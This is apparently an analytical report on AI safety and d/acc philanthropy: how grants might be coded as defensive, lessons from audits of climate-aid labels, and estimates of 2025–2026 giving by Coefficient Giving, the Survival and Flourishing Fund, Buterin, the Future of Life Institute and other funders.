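| Open Philanthropy to SecureBio, early warning | $3.43 million | No | No | Yes | Yes |
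| Tallinn, through SFF, to SecureDNA | $1.5 million | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research | over $70 million | No | No | No | Yes |
| FLI to CARMA | $2.3 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| Buterin to Session, private messaging | 128 ETH | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buterin to SimpleX, private messaging | 128 ETH | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The funders' own pages give most of these amounts. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2025) confirms the SecureBio figure, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the SecureDNA grant as a recommendation, which Tallinn might not finalise. Coefficient Giving reports only a minimum for Redwood. The San Diego figure comes from the university, and the CARMA amount comes from Manifund. Manifund's figure for another grant on the same list, $1.95 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI,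 matches the one in the Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026). Buterin made the two messaging gifts in ether, Ethereum's currency, so their dollar value depends on the conversion date.

Only Buterin's gifts pass all the tests, and the San Diego one does so only on the broad reading. Good Ventures' *University of Pretoria — Far-UVC Study* (2025) describes an experiment to find how much far-UVC light, a kind of ultraviolet, is needed to stop patients with tuberculosis from infecting guinea pigs. Builders could use the result to decide how strong to make the lamps. The Pretoria study is closer to a finished tool than the San Diego gift, but anyone judging by the donor's reasons or wealth would count the San Diego gift and leave out the Pretoria grant.

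The two readings of the product test give different totals mainly because of one grant. Excluding the gifts in ether, the table contains about $5 million of defensive funding under the narrow reading and about $91 million under the broad one, of which Redwood accounts for at least $70 million. Coders should settle the rule for AI safety research first, since a few grants of Redwood's size could outweigh all their other decisions.

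### How far two coders agree

If two people code the same grants separately, the share on which they agree is a poor measure of how well the rule works, because they would agree on some grants by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of grants on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "defensive". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

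Suppose two coders agree on 70 per cent of grants and each marks half of the grants as defensive. By chance, both would say "defensive" a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both would say "not defensive" another quarter, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which means the coders' agreement is only 40 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The two product columns in the table can stand in for two coders, one strict and one lenient. They agree on five of the eight grants, an observed agreement of 0.625. The strict coder marks four grants as defensive and the lenient coder seven, so the expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.5. Kappa is therefore 0.25, which is poor for two people who have read the same descriptions and differ only about research. Eight grants are far too few for a stable estimate, since changing the strict coder's answer on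 the Pretoria study alone would raise kappa to about 0.38.

Kappa has two other limits. It weights every grant equally, so a dispute over $754,525 lowers it as much as a dispute over $70 million. Reporting the disputed dollars next to kappa would address this. Kappa also measures only consistency, so two coders who share a mistaken idea of d/acc would get a high score and a wrong total. To address that, someone outside d/acc and AI safety should do some of the coding.

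The largest available dataset lacks these checks. Manifund warns of errors in Trace's mostly AI-assigned cause labels but doesn't estimate how common they are. The labels also identify only the problem a grant addresses, not whether its product is defensive. A label such as biosecurity is useful for finding candidates, but a person then has to read them. In a database the size of Trace, two coders who can't see the funder's name could reasonably check every large grant and a random sample of the rest by hand.

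### What happened when donors labelled their own climate aid

Donor governments have labelled aid in a similar way since 1998, and researchers have checked the results. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, asks them to score each aid project on each of several environmental aims. A project scores 2 if the aim is its main purpose, 1 if the aim is significant but secondary, and 0 if the project doesn't have that aim. These scores are called the Rio markers, after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. A marker for adapting to climate change was added in 2009.

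In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (2017), Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues read the descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as adaptation for 2012. Of these, 3,444 (66 per cent) did not explicitly target adaptation, and another 439 had descriptions too thin to tell. One of the rejected projects was the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue. Donors had claimed $10.1 billion in adaptation aid, of which the researchers could confirm $2.35 billion.

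Claims that a project was mainly about adaptation were confirmed much more often than claims that adaptation was a secondary aim, of which only about one in nine were confirmed. The secondary category had the loosest requirements and left the most room for exaggeration, and a "partly defensive" label for grants would probably have the same weakness. Eight of the ten most expensive projects also had inflated scores, which is another reason to check large grants first.

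The 66 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had only short public descriptions, and officials may have known more about their own projects. Each project was also coded only once, so agreement between coders (kappa) can't be calculated. But earlier checks with different methods also found that well over half of the marked projects didn't deserve the label.

Kappa can be calculated from an older study, *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2010). It compared donors' climate markers with the researchers' own coding of 636,962 aid projects from 1995 to 2008, which relied mainly on a keyword search. Excluding the 2,867 projects with unclear descriptions, donors and researchers agreed on 97.6 per cent, but kappa is only about 0.35. Nearly all the agreement was on the hundreds of thousands of projects that had nothing to do with climate.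 Raw agreement would be high for the same reason in a database where most grants are not defensive, so it would be little evidence that coders agree on which grants are defensive.

Donors in that study wrongly marked 3,226 projects and left the marker off 12,238 that had some link to climate. The second number may overstate donors' errors, because many of those projects concerned adaptation, which the marker didn't officially cover at the time, and officials may never have screened others. The comparison still suggests that searching for a label can miss more projects than it wrongly includes. For d/acc, missed funding is likely to be the larger error outside the crypto world, because funders like Coefficient Giving have no reason to use the term.

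Some of the wrong labels were careless, such as the climate aid label on a Belgian film festival. Others look self-interested. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that political factors in the donor country systematically influenced the coding, beyond what the projects' content could explain. A paper from Germanwatch, a German environmental group, also attributes errors to rushed coding and unclear definitions.

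Governments had promised large sums for climate aid, so they gained from applying the label loosely. D/acc donors have less reason to inflate their total, because nobody has promised one. Applicants have more reason to stretch the label, since a start-up that wants money from Buterin or his admirers benefits from calling its product defensive. A researcher should therefore give little weight to a recipient's own description unless it identifies the attack and explains how the product stops it.

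Weikmans and colleagues recommend counting only the part of a project that serves the stated aim, and having the recipient country and an international committee confirm the donor's label. For private grants, counting only the relevant part would mean including just the defensive share of general support, such as the $4 million to SecureBio, if the recipient publishes a budget that breaks down its spending. Confirming the label could be as simple as asking grantees what they spent the money on.

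Labels also spread over time. The share of rich countries' direct aid that carried a climate marker rose from 7 per cent in 2009 to 27 per cent, according to Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*. Some of that was a real shift in spending, but Wood and Leng's *Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid* found that the share of Australian projects claimed as adaptation rose quickly after 2019 while total aid didn't grow. The term d/acc dates only from late 2023, so its use could easily grow faster than the funding it describes. To compare 2025 with 2026, coders should apply the same rule to both years and ignore whether a grant's description mentions d/acc.

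## What Coefficient Giving and the other large AI safety funders give

Coefficient Giving supplies most AI safety funding. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The next eight funders together gave about $170 million in 2025. Their combined total for 2026 could be from $300 million to $570 million. The range is wide because most have announced targets but few have published their grants.

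### Coefficient Giving

Two of Coefficient's funds pay for most of its listed work on AI. In 2025 the Navigating Transformative AI Fund made 189 grants worth $324.3 million and the GCR Opportunities Fund made 43 worth $85.0 million, according to Manifund's count of the public lists. The first fund's total doesn't cover all of Coefficient's AI giving, since it is lower than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The combined $409.3 million isn't an exact AI total either, because it includes some grants for other risks.

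The $351 million figure is the best one for comparing years because Coefficient describes its 2026 total in the same way. It may be too low, though, because Coefficient also funds AI policy, which isn't among the three categories. If those grants are missing, the AI total for 2025 could be closer to $409 million.

Nearly all of the $1 billion for 2026 is for AI by Coefficient's own description, but the AI share would be smaller if Manifund's broader label were right. The GCR Opportunities Fund made up 21 per cent of the two lists in 2025. If that share of the $1 billion went to other risks, $790 million would be left for AI. This is probably too low, since some of the fund's grants presumably concern AI as well.

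Outsiders can trace only about half of the billion to particular grants. By mid-October, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund had listed 75 grants for 2026, worth $240.6 million. Three large grants that Coefficient had announced but not listed bring the identifiable AI total to about $480 million. The rest depends on Coefficient's statement that it was on track.

Coefficient's grants also seem to be getting larger. The average grant on that list was $1.7 million in 2025 and $3.2 million in 2026, though late additions could still change the 2026 figure. In September 2026 Coefficient opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to start new AI safety organisations. It offers from $200,000 at the earliest stage to more than $200 million for expansion. One grant at the top of that range would be more than the next eight funders gave in total in 2025.

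### Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis

Longview Philanthropy directed over $75 million to all causes in 2025, and a staff member put the AI part at over $60 million, more than twice the 2024 figure. Longview had aimed for $200 million in 2026, which it said would make it the second-largest funder in the field. It withdrew that aim, and a later job advertisement said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger". If the AI part doubled again, it would reach about $120 million, well short of the original aim.

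Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer and two colleagues founded in 2019. Its earlier names include Polaris Ventures. Its AI grants aim to prevent misuse, protect the welfare of AI systems and help advanced systems cooperate with each other. Macroscopic plans to give "up to $100m" in 2026 across AI, animal welfare and a programme on reason and democracy. Manifund counts the full $100 million as AI safety funding, which must be too high unless Macroscopic gives nothing to its other causes. The $30 million figure for 2025 is also weak, because it comes from a page on the Effective Altruism Forum and not from Macroscopic.

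Astralis Foundation has more than a dozen donors, and Manifund reports that no single donor dominates. In August 2026, Astralis said that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million that year and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of December. Its goal for 2027 is to make $100 million in grants. The 2026 figure probably includes money that Astralis has raised but not yet given away, since otherwise the 2027 goal would mean no growth in its grants.

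Manifund has no 2025 figure for Astralis, but Astralis had raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. That averages about $20 million a year, a reasonable guess for 2025 if the 18 months covered most of that year.

Astralis and Macroscopic also share a call for proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can help make advanced AI safe. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) puts the budget at around $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. If both funders include the whole budget in their totals, adding those totals counts it twice. Applications closed on 23 October and final decisions may take eight weeks, so recipients may not get much of the money until 2027.

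### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the easiest figures to check, because it publishes the amount, recipient and donor for nearly every recommendation. Each evaluator enters an estimate of how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and each donor enters how much to rely on each evaluator. Software uses these numbers to propose grants, which the donors can then adjust.

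Jaan Tallinn was the only donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round, which recommended $34.33 million in grants, compared with an estimate of $10–20 million. SFF had already given another $0.59 million as Speculation Grants, which it makes while applicants wait for a round to finish, so it expected to distribute $34.92 million in total. By SFF's figures, $9.71 million of this is matching pledges, which Tallinn will pay only if the recipients raise money elsewhere. If none of them did, he would pay about $25.2 million.

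The 2026 Main Round recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn's amount was slightly less than he gave in 2025, so all of the growth came from Moskovitz. The grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists for 2026 include about $9.0 million in matching pledges, all of them Tallinn's. Without the pledges, he committed $25.1 million in 2026 and $24.6 million in 2025.

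Only Tallinn funded METR, which measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, giving it up to $2.2 million. Moskovitz paid $3.0 million of the $3.7 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons. He also paid 96 per cent of the $1.6 million for SecureBio and SecureDNA, two biosecurity groups that Tallinn had funded on his own in 2025. Such a change of donor would hardly affect a count of defensive grants, but it would reduce a count of crypto-derived money.

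Evaluators on the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to keep AI from concentrating authority, recommended about half of the 2026 round. Their recommendations totaled $31.22 million, compared with an estimate of $2–4 million. Evaluators also recommend applications from other tracks, so this total doesn't measure d/acc funding. In 2025 they recommended $13.99 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million and those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million.

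About $3.1 million of the 2026 money went to groups working on life extension, food supplies after disasters, animal communication and self-governing jurisdictions, which have little to do with AI. Excluding it would lower the round's total by 5 per cent. In mid-November the Survival and Flourishing Fund still expected to distribute $63.64 million, including Speculation Grants above the recommended amounts.

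The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is also running three themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Tallinn finances all three. SFF estimated $2–4 million for each, with results due by the end of November 2026. The self-enhancement round has the strongest case for counting as AI safety, because SFF presents enhanced human intelligence as a way for people to keep pace with AI. SFF welcomes AI-related applications to the other two rounds but doesn't require a connection to AI, so it makes sense to leave those rounds out.

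SFF's estimates tend to be too low. Of the 13 rounds whose results it has announced since 2019, including the 2026 Main Round, nine exceeded its estimate and none fell below it. The themed rounds could easily total more than the estimated $6–12 million.

Tallinn's AI safety giving for 2026 comes to about $44 million including his $10 million for Lightcone Commons, or $50–56 million if the themed rounds are added at their estimated size. He has also promised at least $5 million for a prize to encourage frontier AI companies to inspect each other's security. The prize has no deadline, so it shouldn't count towards his 2026 total until someone wins it.

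### Lightcone Commons and the smaller funds

When Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026, it expected to handle about $20 million in its first round, as its founder wrote in *Lightcone Commons*. On 12 October Nathan Young, one of its evaluators, said the round would probably advise on around $50 million, and by November the platform itself put the total at about $45 million. Although Lightcone Commons had settled the round's grants by mid-November, the best available figure is still that $45 million, which is an expected total.

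The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving is much harder to determine. Manifund estimates that the fund gave $15 million in 2025, and has two figures for 2026, $25 million and $40 million. The fund says only that it has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants since September 2023. Its public account on Manifund shows $1.75 million in 2025 and $2.77 million in 2026 up to 1 November, but the fund also gives through other channels.

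Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects in February 2025. In early 2026 it made 21 awards for a different group of projects without giving a total. It also closed three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026, but had not named any winners by 1 November and never published the calls' combined budget. One of the three, on safety when many AI systems interact, offers up to $10 million from five funders combined. Manifund's $20 million for 2026 is a guess.

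The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, in 20 grants. It had roughly $3.7 million left when it closed, and set aside about $2.8 million of that for existing applicants and $0.9 million to start its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor had published no grants by November, according to Manifund.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

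In the table, "published" means the funder has reported a total or listed its grants, "target" means it has announced a plan, and "estimate" means someone has inferred the figure. The low column for 2026 is based on no growth over 2025 unless there is evidence of a higher figure. The high column uses the targets and estimates in full.

| Funder | 2025 | Status | 2026, low | 2026, high | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
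| Coefficient Giving, AI only | $351 million | Published | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | Target |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Published minimum | $60 million | $200 million | Target, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Estimate | $30 million | $100 million | Target for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | $20 million | Estimate | $60 million | $100 million | Target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million | Published | $63.1 million | $63.1 million | Published |
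| Lightcone Commons | none | Not yet launched | $45 million | $45 million | Estimate |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | Estimate | $25 million | $40 million | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | Published | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| LTFF and successor | $1.2 million | Published | $4 million | $4 million | Estimate |
| Total | about $520 million | | about $1,300 million | about $1,570 million | |

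Only SFF has published figures for both years. Coefficient accounts for about 67 per cent of the total in 2025 and between 64 and 77 per cent in 2026, so an error in its row matters more than errors in all the other rows combined. Using the $790 million figure for Coefficient's AI grants would lower both 2026 totals by $210 million. Removing known double counting, including the funding call that Astralis and Macroscopic share, would lower them by at most about $46 million.

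The table leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, whose AI resilience programme pays for protection against biological and cyber attacks as well as AI safety. Including Manifund's guess of $250 million for it would raise the high total to about $1.82 billion. Three smaller grantmakers (BlueDot Impact, Jan Beckers's fund and Manifund's own platform) would add about $29 million.

### Which funders are effective altruist

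The LTFF is the only funder in the table whose formal structure links it to effective altruism. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and EA Funds runs its successor. Counting only these two funds would put effective-altruist AI safety funding at $1.2 million in 2025, which is clearly too narrow a count.

Coefficient developed alongside effective altruism and still invites applications for events about it, so most people would count it as an effective-altruist funder. Manifund describes the work that Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis fund but doesn't record whether they accept that label. Macroscopic's combination of AI and animal welfare fits the movement's usual causes, though this is weak evidence.

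SFF states its goal as the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. Liron Shapira, one of its 2026 evaluators, places Tallinn's giving in "the AI safety and effective altruism ecosystem" (Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*). The Lightcone Commons team describes what it builds as "opinionatedly neutral" and wants donors who disagree with each other to use it. Schmidt Sciences has the weakest connection to effective altruism.

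Coefficient and the two EA Funds programmes total $352 million for 2025, and all the funders except Schmidt total about $510 million. Which total is used matters less for the comparison than it might seem, because Coefficient alone makes up more than two-thirds of the larger one.

### Growth since 2023

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to the overview of the field's funding from 2014 to 2024. Its $351 million for 2025 is nearly eight times as much, and $1 billion in 2026 would be about 22 times as much, which means its funding would have nearly tripled each year on average.

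Some of the increase up to 2025 reflects what is counted, since the $351 million includes security and fieldbuilding. With Coefficient's figure for technical AI safety alone, $157 million, the rise would be only a little over threefold. That probably understates the growth, because the 2023 figure may not have been limited to technical research. Differences in what is counted could explain as much as $194 million of the $305 million rise, but probably explain less.

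The increase from 2025 to 2026 is harder to dismiss, because Coefficient uses the same definition for both years. Spreading its Epoch AI and Redwood Research grants over their full terms would reduce the 2026 total by about $80 million. Removing its largest grant, $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, would still leave $760 million, more than twice the 2025 figure.

SFF has announced its rounds in much the same way since 2019, so its totals help show whether donors other than Coefficient grew as fast. The rounds in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to $5.4 million in 2020, $19.4 million in 2021 and $18.1 million in 2022. The total was about $33 million in 2023, excluding the Lightspeed grants, and $35 million in 2025. The 2024 figure is unclear because the announced rounds add up to about $24 million while a chart on SFF's homepage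 gives $41 million, which may include grants made outside the rounds. SFF's totals from 2023 until Moskovitz joined in 2026 don't show anything like Coefficient's growth.

Other donors joined Tallinn before Moskovitz did. Survival and Flourishing Fund records list several donors in the second round of 2023, with Tallinn the largest, so the 2023 total overstates his own giving. His giving may have increased more between 2023 and 2025 than the round totals suggest.

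Most of the growth in 2026 comes from a couple who were already the field's biggest donors. Coefficient's increase and Moskovitz's gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons come to about $680 million, which is 65 per cent of the rise from 2025 to the high 2026 total and 88 per cent of the rise to the low one. Other donors probably supplied little, if any, of Coefficient's money. Better reporting accounts for only a small part of the growth, since the one large gap in the 2025 figures is Astralis, at about $20 million.

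New donors may matter more from now on. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected a lot of new money from people able to sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Astralis won't receive this money directly because it refuses donations from employees of the major AI companies. Longview, which advises people giving at least $1 million a year, is a more likely route.

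The existing donors' wealth may depend on the same companies. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied up in AI. According to Shapira, Tallinn led Anthropic's first major investment round and is one of its largest shareholders, though he also did well out of cryptocurrency. Chen asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose around 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter on the draft cited a 10 per cent estimate from the AI model Claude and would have guessed higher. Another thought the loss of funding might then matter less, since money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

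## What donors with cryptocurrency fortunes give

The largest crypto-derived gift to AI safety is Vitalik Buterin's 2021 donation to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which is still spending it. That donation paid for nearly all of the $26.7 million in grants that FLI made in 2025, but Buterin has no say in those grants. The amount that he and his own funds gave in 2025 is much less certain. Confirmed gifts total less than $1 million, and a plausible maximum is about $40 million.

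### The Shiba Inu gifts

Early in 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, sent Buterin half of the supply as a marketing stunt. Haig writes in *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* that Buterin destroyed 90 per cent of his coins, then worth more than $6 billion, and sent the rest to CryptoRelief. Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the Polygon blockchain network, had launched that charity in April 2021 to fight Covid-19 in India.

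Haig's account leaves out the second recipient, FLI. Buterin expected the tokens to raise $10–25 million, but the reported proceeds were about $500 million. That figure could be FLI's share or the total for both recipients.

The Future of Life Institute's tax filings show that the $500 million fits the institute alone. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which republishes the filings, lists contributions received of $0.5 million in 2020, $670.5 million in 2021 and about $22,000 in 2022. The institute lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 but ended the year with net assets of $537.1 million, up from $2.4 million a year earlier.

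CryptoRelief also received SHIB, which was worth $1 billion in May 2021 according to Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research*. CoinGape puts the whole gift, including 500 ether, at over $1.5 billion and says CryptoRelief reportedly sold over $400 million of the tokens. If so, the two recipients together raised more than $900 million.

The institute's share has at least four defensible values:

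| Way of valuing the gift to FLI | Amount |
|---|---|
| What Buterin expected the tokens to raise | $10–25 million |
| Market value when he gave them | $665 million |
| Market value minus the institute's 2021 losses on sales | about $541 million |
| The same, minus its 2022 investment losses | about $391 million |

The last two rows assume that all the losses were on Buterin's gift, which must be nearly right because the Future of Life Institute owned so little before it. The 2022 loss of $150.8 million comes from accounts that the institute filed with the German parliament's lobbying register. Some of that loss was probably on shares, since the institute had by then moved a large part of the money out of crypto.

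The right figure for a 2021 total is $665 million, because that is what the donor gave up at the time, but $391 million is closer to what the field had left to spend.

### What CryptoRelief gave back

CryptoRelief returned $100 million to Buterin at the start of 2022. He used it to set up Balvi, which funds riskier Covid research than CryptoRelief did and works worldwide. In June 2023 Buterin and Nailwal announced a further $100 million. According to Haig, $90 million of this came from CryptoRelief's SHIB money and $10 million from Buterin.

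Only that $10 million was new. The other $190 million came from the 2021 gift, so a list that includes both the gift to CryptoRelief and the later transfers to Buterin counts the $190 million twice.

Nailwal said in 2023 that CryptoRelief had also kept more than $200 million for projects in India. Together with the $190 million, that accounts for about $390 million of the "over $400 million" in sales, leaving very little to cover the charity's earlier spending on Covid relief. Either the sales raised well over $400 million, or Nailwal's figure included the $90 million that was about to leave the charity.

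Balvi and its successor, Kanro, have therefore had about $200 million to give away, but the amounts of only a few of their grants are public. The largest of these is $15 million to the University of California San Diego. Cryptonary reports another $4 million for EPIWATCH, a tool that searches news headlines and social media for early signs of an outbreak. These two grants total $19 million, less than a tenth of the money.

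The yearly figures have to be inferred from the amount paid into the funds. If the funds spread $200 million evenly over 2022 to 2026, they gave $40 million a year; over ten years, it would be $20 million a year. A programme that began during the pandemic may have spent most of its money early, so the 2025 figure could be close to zero. The range for 2025 and 2026 is therefore $0–40 million a year, and no public information supports a narrower one.

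A researcher could make a better estimate, because Buterin published Balvi's wallet address when he announced the fund. Adding up a year's outgoing transfers would give a ceiling on grants from that wallet. The researcher would then have to remove transfers to exchanges and to the fund's other wallets, and match the large remaining ones to grantees. The total would still omit payments made in dollars.

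Nearly all of this is biosecurity money and belongs in that column.

### Where the institute's money went

In 2022 the institute recorded $372.7 million in grants, almost as much as Coefficient Giving committed to AI in all of 2025. Little of it reached outside groups that year. *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in the grant directory Kindora, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation, both related organisations. The Lightcone Foundation shares only a name with Lightcone Commons and Lightcone Infrastructure.

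Kindora's list doesn't account for roughly $180 million of the 2022 grants. That is more than Lightcone received, so a second large pool of Buterin's money may exist.

Lightcone works as the institute's endowment. According to tax filings republished on the site Siviq, Lightcone's four board members in 2022 included Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and Jaan Tallinn. All four also sat on the institute's board. Lightcone ended 2022 with $147.7 million, almost all in shares, hedge funds and stakes in private companies.

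The institute's grants and total spending since then look like this:

| Year | Grants | Total spending | Received from Lightcone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $372.7 million | $379.0 million | none |
| 2023 | $9.2 million | $16.3 million | $4.25 million |
| 2024 | $7.3 million | $17.4 million | $21.05 million |
| 2025 | $26.7 million | $46.2 million | $45.2 million |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, and those for 2025 come from its *Financial Statements*. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists the $4.25 million and $21.05 million payments under 2026, but the amounts match what the institute received in 2023 and 2024, so using Kindora's dates would put about $25 million in the wrong year.

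The 2023 row also shows money circulating between related bodies. Kindora lists a second grant from the institute to Lightcone, for $6.5 million. It must date from 2023, because neither Lightcone's 2022 return nor the institute's 2024 grant list includes it. So in 2023 the institute sent Lightcone $6.5 million and got $4.25 million back. Only about $2.7 million of the institute's $9.2 million in grants went elsewhere.

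In 2025 Lightcone supplied $45.20 million of the institute's $45.23 million in contributions. The institute's spending that year is therefore crypto-derived under the wealth test, although some of it is profit from shares that Lightcone bought with the original money.

The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, of which $26.7 million (58 per cent) went to grants. It also spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, three times as much as in 2024, and $5.0 million on staff. The grants figure is the one to compare with other grantmakers, since the totals for Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund exclude staff and publicity. The institute's public grant list for 2025 accounts for only about a quarter of the $26.7 million.

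Spending at this level may not last. Kindora gives Lightcone's total assets as $174.4 million, probably at the end of 2024. At $45 million a year, that money would run out in about four years unless the fund's investments grew or the institute found other donors. The safest assumption for 2026 is another $26.7 million in grants, though this only repeats last year's figure.

### Why the institute's money no longer counts as d/acc

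The d/acc total excludes the Future of Life Institute's spending because Buterin doesn't control it. The institute's *Finances* page calls his gift "unconditional" and describes him as its largest donor by far, with no formal or informal role in its decisions. He publicly distanced himself from the institute in March 2026.

The two sides also differ about method. The institute pays for AI policy work, advocacy and public campaigns, including advocacy around the EU's AI Act, while d/acc is mainly about building things that protect people.

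Some of the institute's money would still pass the product test. The institute and Lightcone have given about $16 million over several years to the Improve the News Foundation, partly for "improved truth-finding tools", which are close to what Buterin means by information defence. In 2024 the institute also paid Mithril Security $1.45 million for research on more secure computing hardware, according to Siviq. It paid Mithril as a contractor, so the work doesn't appear in any list of grants.

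Other grants meet none of the criteria except that the donor has a cryptocurrency fortune. They include $1.1 million to help launch a platform for conserving the Earth's biodiversity, which is neither AI safety nor protection against attack.

It is cleanest to give the institute its own row, count it as crypto-derived, and leave it out of the d/acc total. A researcher who wants a product-based figure can then add back the truth-finding and security grants one by one.

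### Buterin's 2026 money

On 30 January 2026 Buterin withdrew 16,384 ether (ETH), then worth about $44.7 million, to pay for open-source technology over the next few years. He wants a complete set of secure and verifiable software and hardware, from operating systems and chips to tools for finance, communication, governance and biotechnology. Most of this fits his idea of cyber and biological defence, so the money counts as d/acc on the reasons test. It may also pass through Kanro, in which case adding Kanro's giving to Buterin's would count it twice.

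Vitalik Buterin had sold 17,196 ETH for about $34.96 million by 26 February, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin ETH sales hit $35 million, exceeding planned 16,384 ETH allocation* (2026). He received about $2,030 per coin, down from roughly $2,730 on the day he withdrew them, so the money was worth about a quarter less than the headline figure. He also sold 812 ETH more than he had announced, and it is unclear whether the extra sales were for the same purpose.

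If "the next few years" means three to five years, the amount he received comes to $7–12 million a year, and the January value comes to $9–15 million. The lower range is the better estimate because grantees can only receive the dollars that the sales produced.

Even that range is only a budget. The public record of Buterin's coin sales doesn't show who received the money. He has set aside money without naming most of the recipients, so his $35 million shouldn't be counted as a commitment in the 2026 total.

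The grants under Buterin's control that have a confirmed amount mostly predate the 2026 sales:

- $15 million from Balvi to the University of California San Diego
- $4 million from Balvi for EPIWATCH
- 128 ETH each to the messaging apps Session and SimpleX, in November 2025, worth about $0.8 million in total at the time

He also gave $4 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2021, which counts as AI safety funding but predates the term d/acc.

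The confirmed total for 2025 is therefore about $0.8 million, which is surely less than he gave. The working range for 2026 is $7–12 million, but a single large grant from the new money would put him above it, and a slow start would leave him far below it.

### Jaan Tallinn

The share of Tallinn's wealth held in crypto is not public, but an estimate from around 2024 put his whole fortune at about $900 million.

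He promised that for several years he would fund grants each year worth at least 20,000 times the lowest price of ether in that year. The minimum was $23.8 million in 2023, when ether's lowest price was about $1,190, and $42 million in 2024, when it was $2,100. The higher ether price alone raised the minimum by more than three-quarters.

He gave more than the minimum in both years, about $44 million in 2023 and $51 million in 2024. The price of ether set the minimum but didn't determine how much he gave, which rose by 16 per cent while the minimum rose by 76 per cent.

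The pledge shows that he held enough ether, or was confident enough in it, to make a promise in that form, but not what share of his wealth was in crypto. At the 2024 price, 20,000 ETH was worth less than 5 per cent of a $900 million fortune. He may have owned much more ether than that, or paid for the grants by selling other assets.

The pledge covered the years up to 2024, so it doesn't set a minimum for 2025 or 2026. If the formula still applied, the minimum for 2026 would be no more than about $36 million, because ether traded as low as $1,816 in February. That is less than the roughly $44 million he has committed to AI safety this year.

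Counting all of Tallinn's giving as crypto-derived, instead of none of it, adds $34.3 million to the wealth-test total for 2025 and about $44 million for 2026.

### Jed McCaleb

Jed McCaleb co-founded the crypto companies Ripple and Stellar, so his philanthropy clearly counts as giving from a cryptocurrency fortune. He gives mainly through the Navigation Fund, which makes grants for several causes, and the Astera Institute, which conducts and funds scientific research.

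The Navigation Fund once announced that it would give $20 million a year for AI safety, but there is no sign that it did, so the best estimate is zero until a grant list or tax return shows otherwise.

Astera funds research on building general AI by studying how the brain works, which is AI capabilities research even if the people doing it care about safety. It also funds open science, which d/acc supporters would like, but open publication alone doesn't make a project defensive. McCaleb's total philanthropy would therefore be a poor measure of his giving to either AI safety or d/acc.

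### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money from the founders of the FTX crypto exchange, and it made grants for effective-altruist reasons. According to its archived grant list, it gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects from February to August that year. One of the largest grants was $5 million to Ought to build Elicit, a research assistant that uses AI.

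Recipients may not have kept all of this money, because FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and a US bankruptcy estate can try to recover payments made in the months before the filing. Grants from mid-August onwards were most at risk, so a cautious total excludes them. Even the $32 million may be too high if some earlier grants were never paid in full.

The fund adds nothing to the totals for 2025 and 2026.

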